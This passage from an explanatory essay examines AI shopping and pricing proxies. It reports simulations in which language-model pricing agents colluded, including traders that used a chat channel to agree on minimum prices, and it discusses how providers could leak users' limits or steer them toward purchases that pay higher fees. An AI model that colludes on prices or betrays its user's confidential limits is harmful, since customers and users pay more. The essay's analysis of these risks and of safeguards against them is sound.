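On average, Lee's mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the uniform ones. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than uniform markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. Lee used each company's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting, so stronger models may behave differently. But the results give little reason to think that buying proxies from different providers is enough to keep prices competitive.

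An instruction not to collude may not be enough either. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini colluded less when given such an instruction. But in *Institutional AI* (2026), in which firms chose quantities, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. Agents that can talk to each other may also collude explicitly. A forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, describes simulated traders that used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices, although their only goal was to maximise their own profit.

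In all of these pricing experiments, the proxies served their principals, the firms, at customers' expense, so a loyal proxy can still harm the other side of the market. The evidence so far comes from simulations, because language models have not been setting prices long enough to generate large-scale public data.

### What providers say about the information

The main providers' policies differ most on advertising. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, it promised that the adverts wouldn't influence answers and that it wouldn't share conversations with advertisers or sell them users' data. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would remain free of adverts. Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise adverts in most countries since December 2025. That policy is older than Meta's shopping agent, Muse, but it shows how the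 company may profit from what people tell an assistant.

Most providers also use some consumer conversations for training. OpenAI does so unless the user opts out, but by default it doesn't train on business customers' data. Anthropic changed its terms in 2025 to ask consumers whether they allow training, and it keeps the conversations of those who agree for up to five years. Google's privacy notice for Gemini has warned that human reviewers may read some conversations, which Google may keep for up to three years even if the user deletes her activity.

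Training on conversations is unlikely to reveal one buyer's limit to one seller, but many such conversations could help a provider predict what similar people will pay. A provider that promises not to give conversations to advertisers can also still use them internally. If an advertiser can pay to reach people shopping for expensive headphones, it learns something about everyone who clicks, even without reading their conversations.

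Fees from merchants create another conflict of interest. OpenAI charged merchants a small fee on purchases completed through Instant Checkout. In its 2025 announcement, it said that product results were unsponsored and didn't favour items with Instant Checkout, but that offering it could be one factor in how merchants selling the same product were ranked.

Suppose a provider earned 2 percent of each sale. In the earlier headphone example, it would get $1.60 if the shopper bought the Sport pair for $80 and $2.80 if she bought the Studio pair for $140. It would therefore earn $1.20 more from a choice that leaves her $30 worse off. A provider that earns its money from subscriptions has less reason to steer her. A retailer that runs its own proxy has a stronger incentive than the provider on commission, because it keeps its whole profit margin on the goods.

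All of this concerns incentives and permissions. There appears to be no documented case of an AI provider giving a shopper's limit to a merchant or choosing a worse product for her to earn a higher fee. Outsiders would have trouble detecting either practice.

### Whether the provider owes its user loyalty

A human agent who told the seller his client's limit would usually be breaking the law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, requires an agent to act loyally for the client's benefit. He may not use her confidential information for himself or others, or act for the other side without her consent. For example, an estate agent who works for both buyer and seller generally needs both to consent.

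Software can't owe such a duty, because the *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. The provider could owe one if it agreed to act on the user's behalf and under her control. A company doesn't become a legal agent just by calling its product an "agent", and it may still be one even if its terms of service disclaim that role. It is still uncertain how courts will treat providers of shopping proxies. A provider could use the appeals court's reasoning in the Perplexity case to argue that it only supplies a tool and owes its users no special loyalty, though that case concerned an anti-hacking law.

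Other laws cover parts of the problem. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. The European Union's data protection law limits the purposes for which a company may use personal data and lets people object to its use for direct marketing. Neither protection requires a proxy to look for the best deal for its user. A provider could clearly disclose that it favours merchants who pay it, obtain valid consent for its use of data, and still serve its users badly.

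Competition law protects the other side of the market when rivals share a proxy. Fish and colleagues quote a joint brief in which the FTC and the US Department of Justice argue that competitors who delegate key decisions to "a common algorithm" may be acting together, which antitrust law can treat like an agreement. Keppo and colleagues cite the Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, as an example of a case aimed at information sharing. Laws that generally require an agreement are harder to apply to agents that arrive at high prices separately, as they did in the experiments.

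### What each safeguard protects

Technical and organisational safeguards can make up for some of these gaps, but each protects against only some misuses of a principal's value.

| Safeguard | Provider tells the seller her limit | Operator inserts a bid of 99 | Provider withholds a client's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed commitments | no help | prevents it if unopened bids cost enough | no help |
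| Computation split among several parties | no help | prevents it unless the parties collude | no help |
| Proxy on secure hardware | helps if outsiders can check the program | helps with a rising price | helps if the program keeps clients apart |
| Proxy on the user's device | prevents it if the software sends nothing back | helps with a rising price | prevents it |
| Audit | may detect it | detects it if the auditor can identify real bidders | detects it if the auditor sees clients' instructions |
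| Separate companies | weakens the motive | helps with a rising price | prevents it if rivals use different providers |

Sealed commitments are the digital version of a sealed envelope. Each bidder first publishes a scrambled version of her bid, which nobody can read and she can't change. Once all the bids are in, everyone reveals theirs. This prevents an operator from inventing a bid of 99 after seeing one of 100. It could still submit false bids of 80, 90, 99 and 110 in advance and reveal only the three below 100. The rules can deter this by requiring a deposit for every bid, which the bidder forfeits if she doesn't reveal it. Here the deposit would have to exceed 29, the operator's gain from raising the price from 70 to 99. The method protects the price but not the bidders' privacy, because even the losing bids become visible at the end.

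Splitting the computation can protect both. In 2008, Danish sugar-beet farmers traded production contracts in an auction that ran on three computers. One belonged to Danisco, the only company that processed their beets, one to the farmers' association and one to a group of researchers. The computers calculated the price together, but none could read the bids alone. The farmers had reason to want this because Danisco could have learned from their bids how profitable their farms were and used that in later negotiations. Such a system doesn't prevent an earlier leak, when a principal explains her wishes to a proxy on its provider's computers.

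Secure hardware addresses that stage with a chip that keeps a program's memory hidden even from the company that owns the computer, and certifies which program is running. This can stop the provider's employees from reading a buyer's limit. But the program itself could send the limit to the seller, so someone independent has to inspect the program's code. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

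A proxy that runs on the user's own phone or computer doesn't need to send the provider any information. In an ascending auction, it also restores the format's protection, because the operator sees only whether she is still bidding and has no maximum to exploit. In a sealed second-price auction, the proxy still has to send the operator her full bid. The main drawback is that models small enough to run on a phone tend to be weaker, and in Project Deal the people with the weaker model got worse prices and fewer deals. A shopper might lose more from poor bargaining than she would have lost from a leak. The proxy can also still reveal her limit in conversation.

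Auditors can check some things that users can't. In an auction, they can confirm that the second-highest bid came from a real person who would have had to pay it. To look for leaks, they could send two proxies to buy the same headphones at a posted price, one with a limit of $90 and the other with a limit of $150. If the shop repeatedly quoted the second proxy a higher price, that would suggest the limits were leaking. The result is harder to interpret in bargaining, where a proxy with a higher limit may simply bargain less hard. An auditor who sees every client's instructions also becomes one more party that could leak them.

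The oldest remedy is to use a proxy whose provider has no stake in the shop or auction, as stamp collectors did with independent agents. Amazon's attempts to keep out other companies' proxies also matter for this reason. If a marketplace allows only its own proxy, a shopper who uses one can't keep her limit from the company that sells her the goods.
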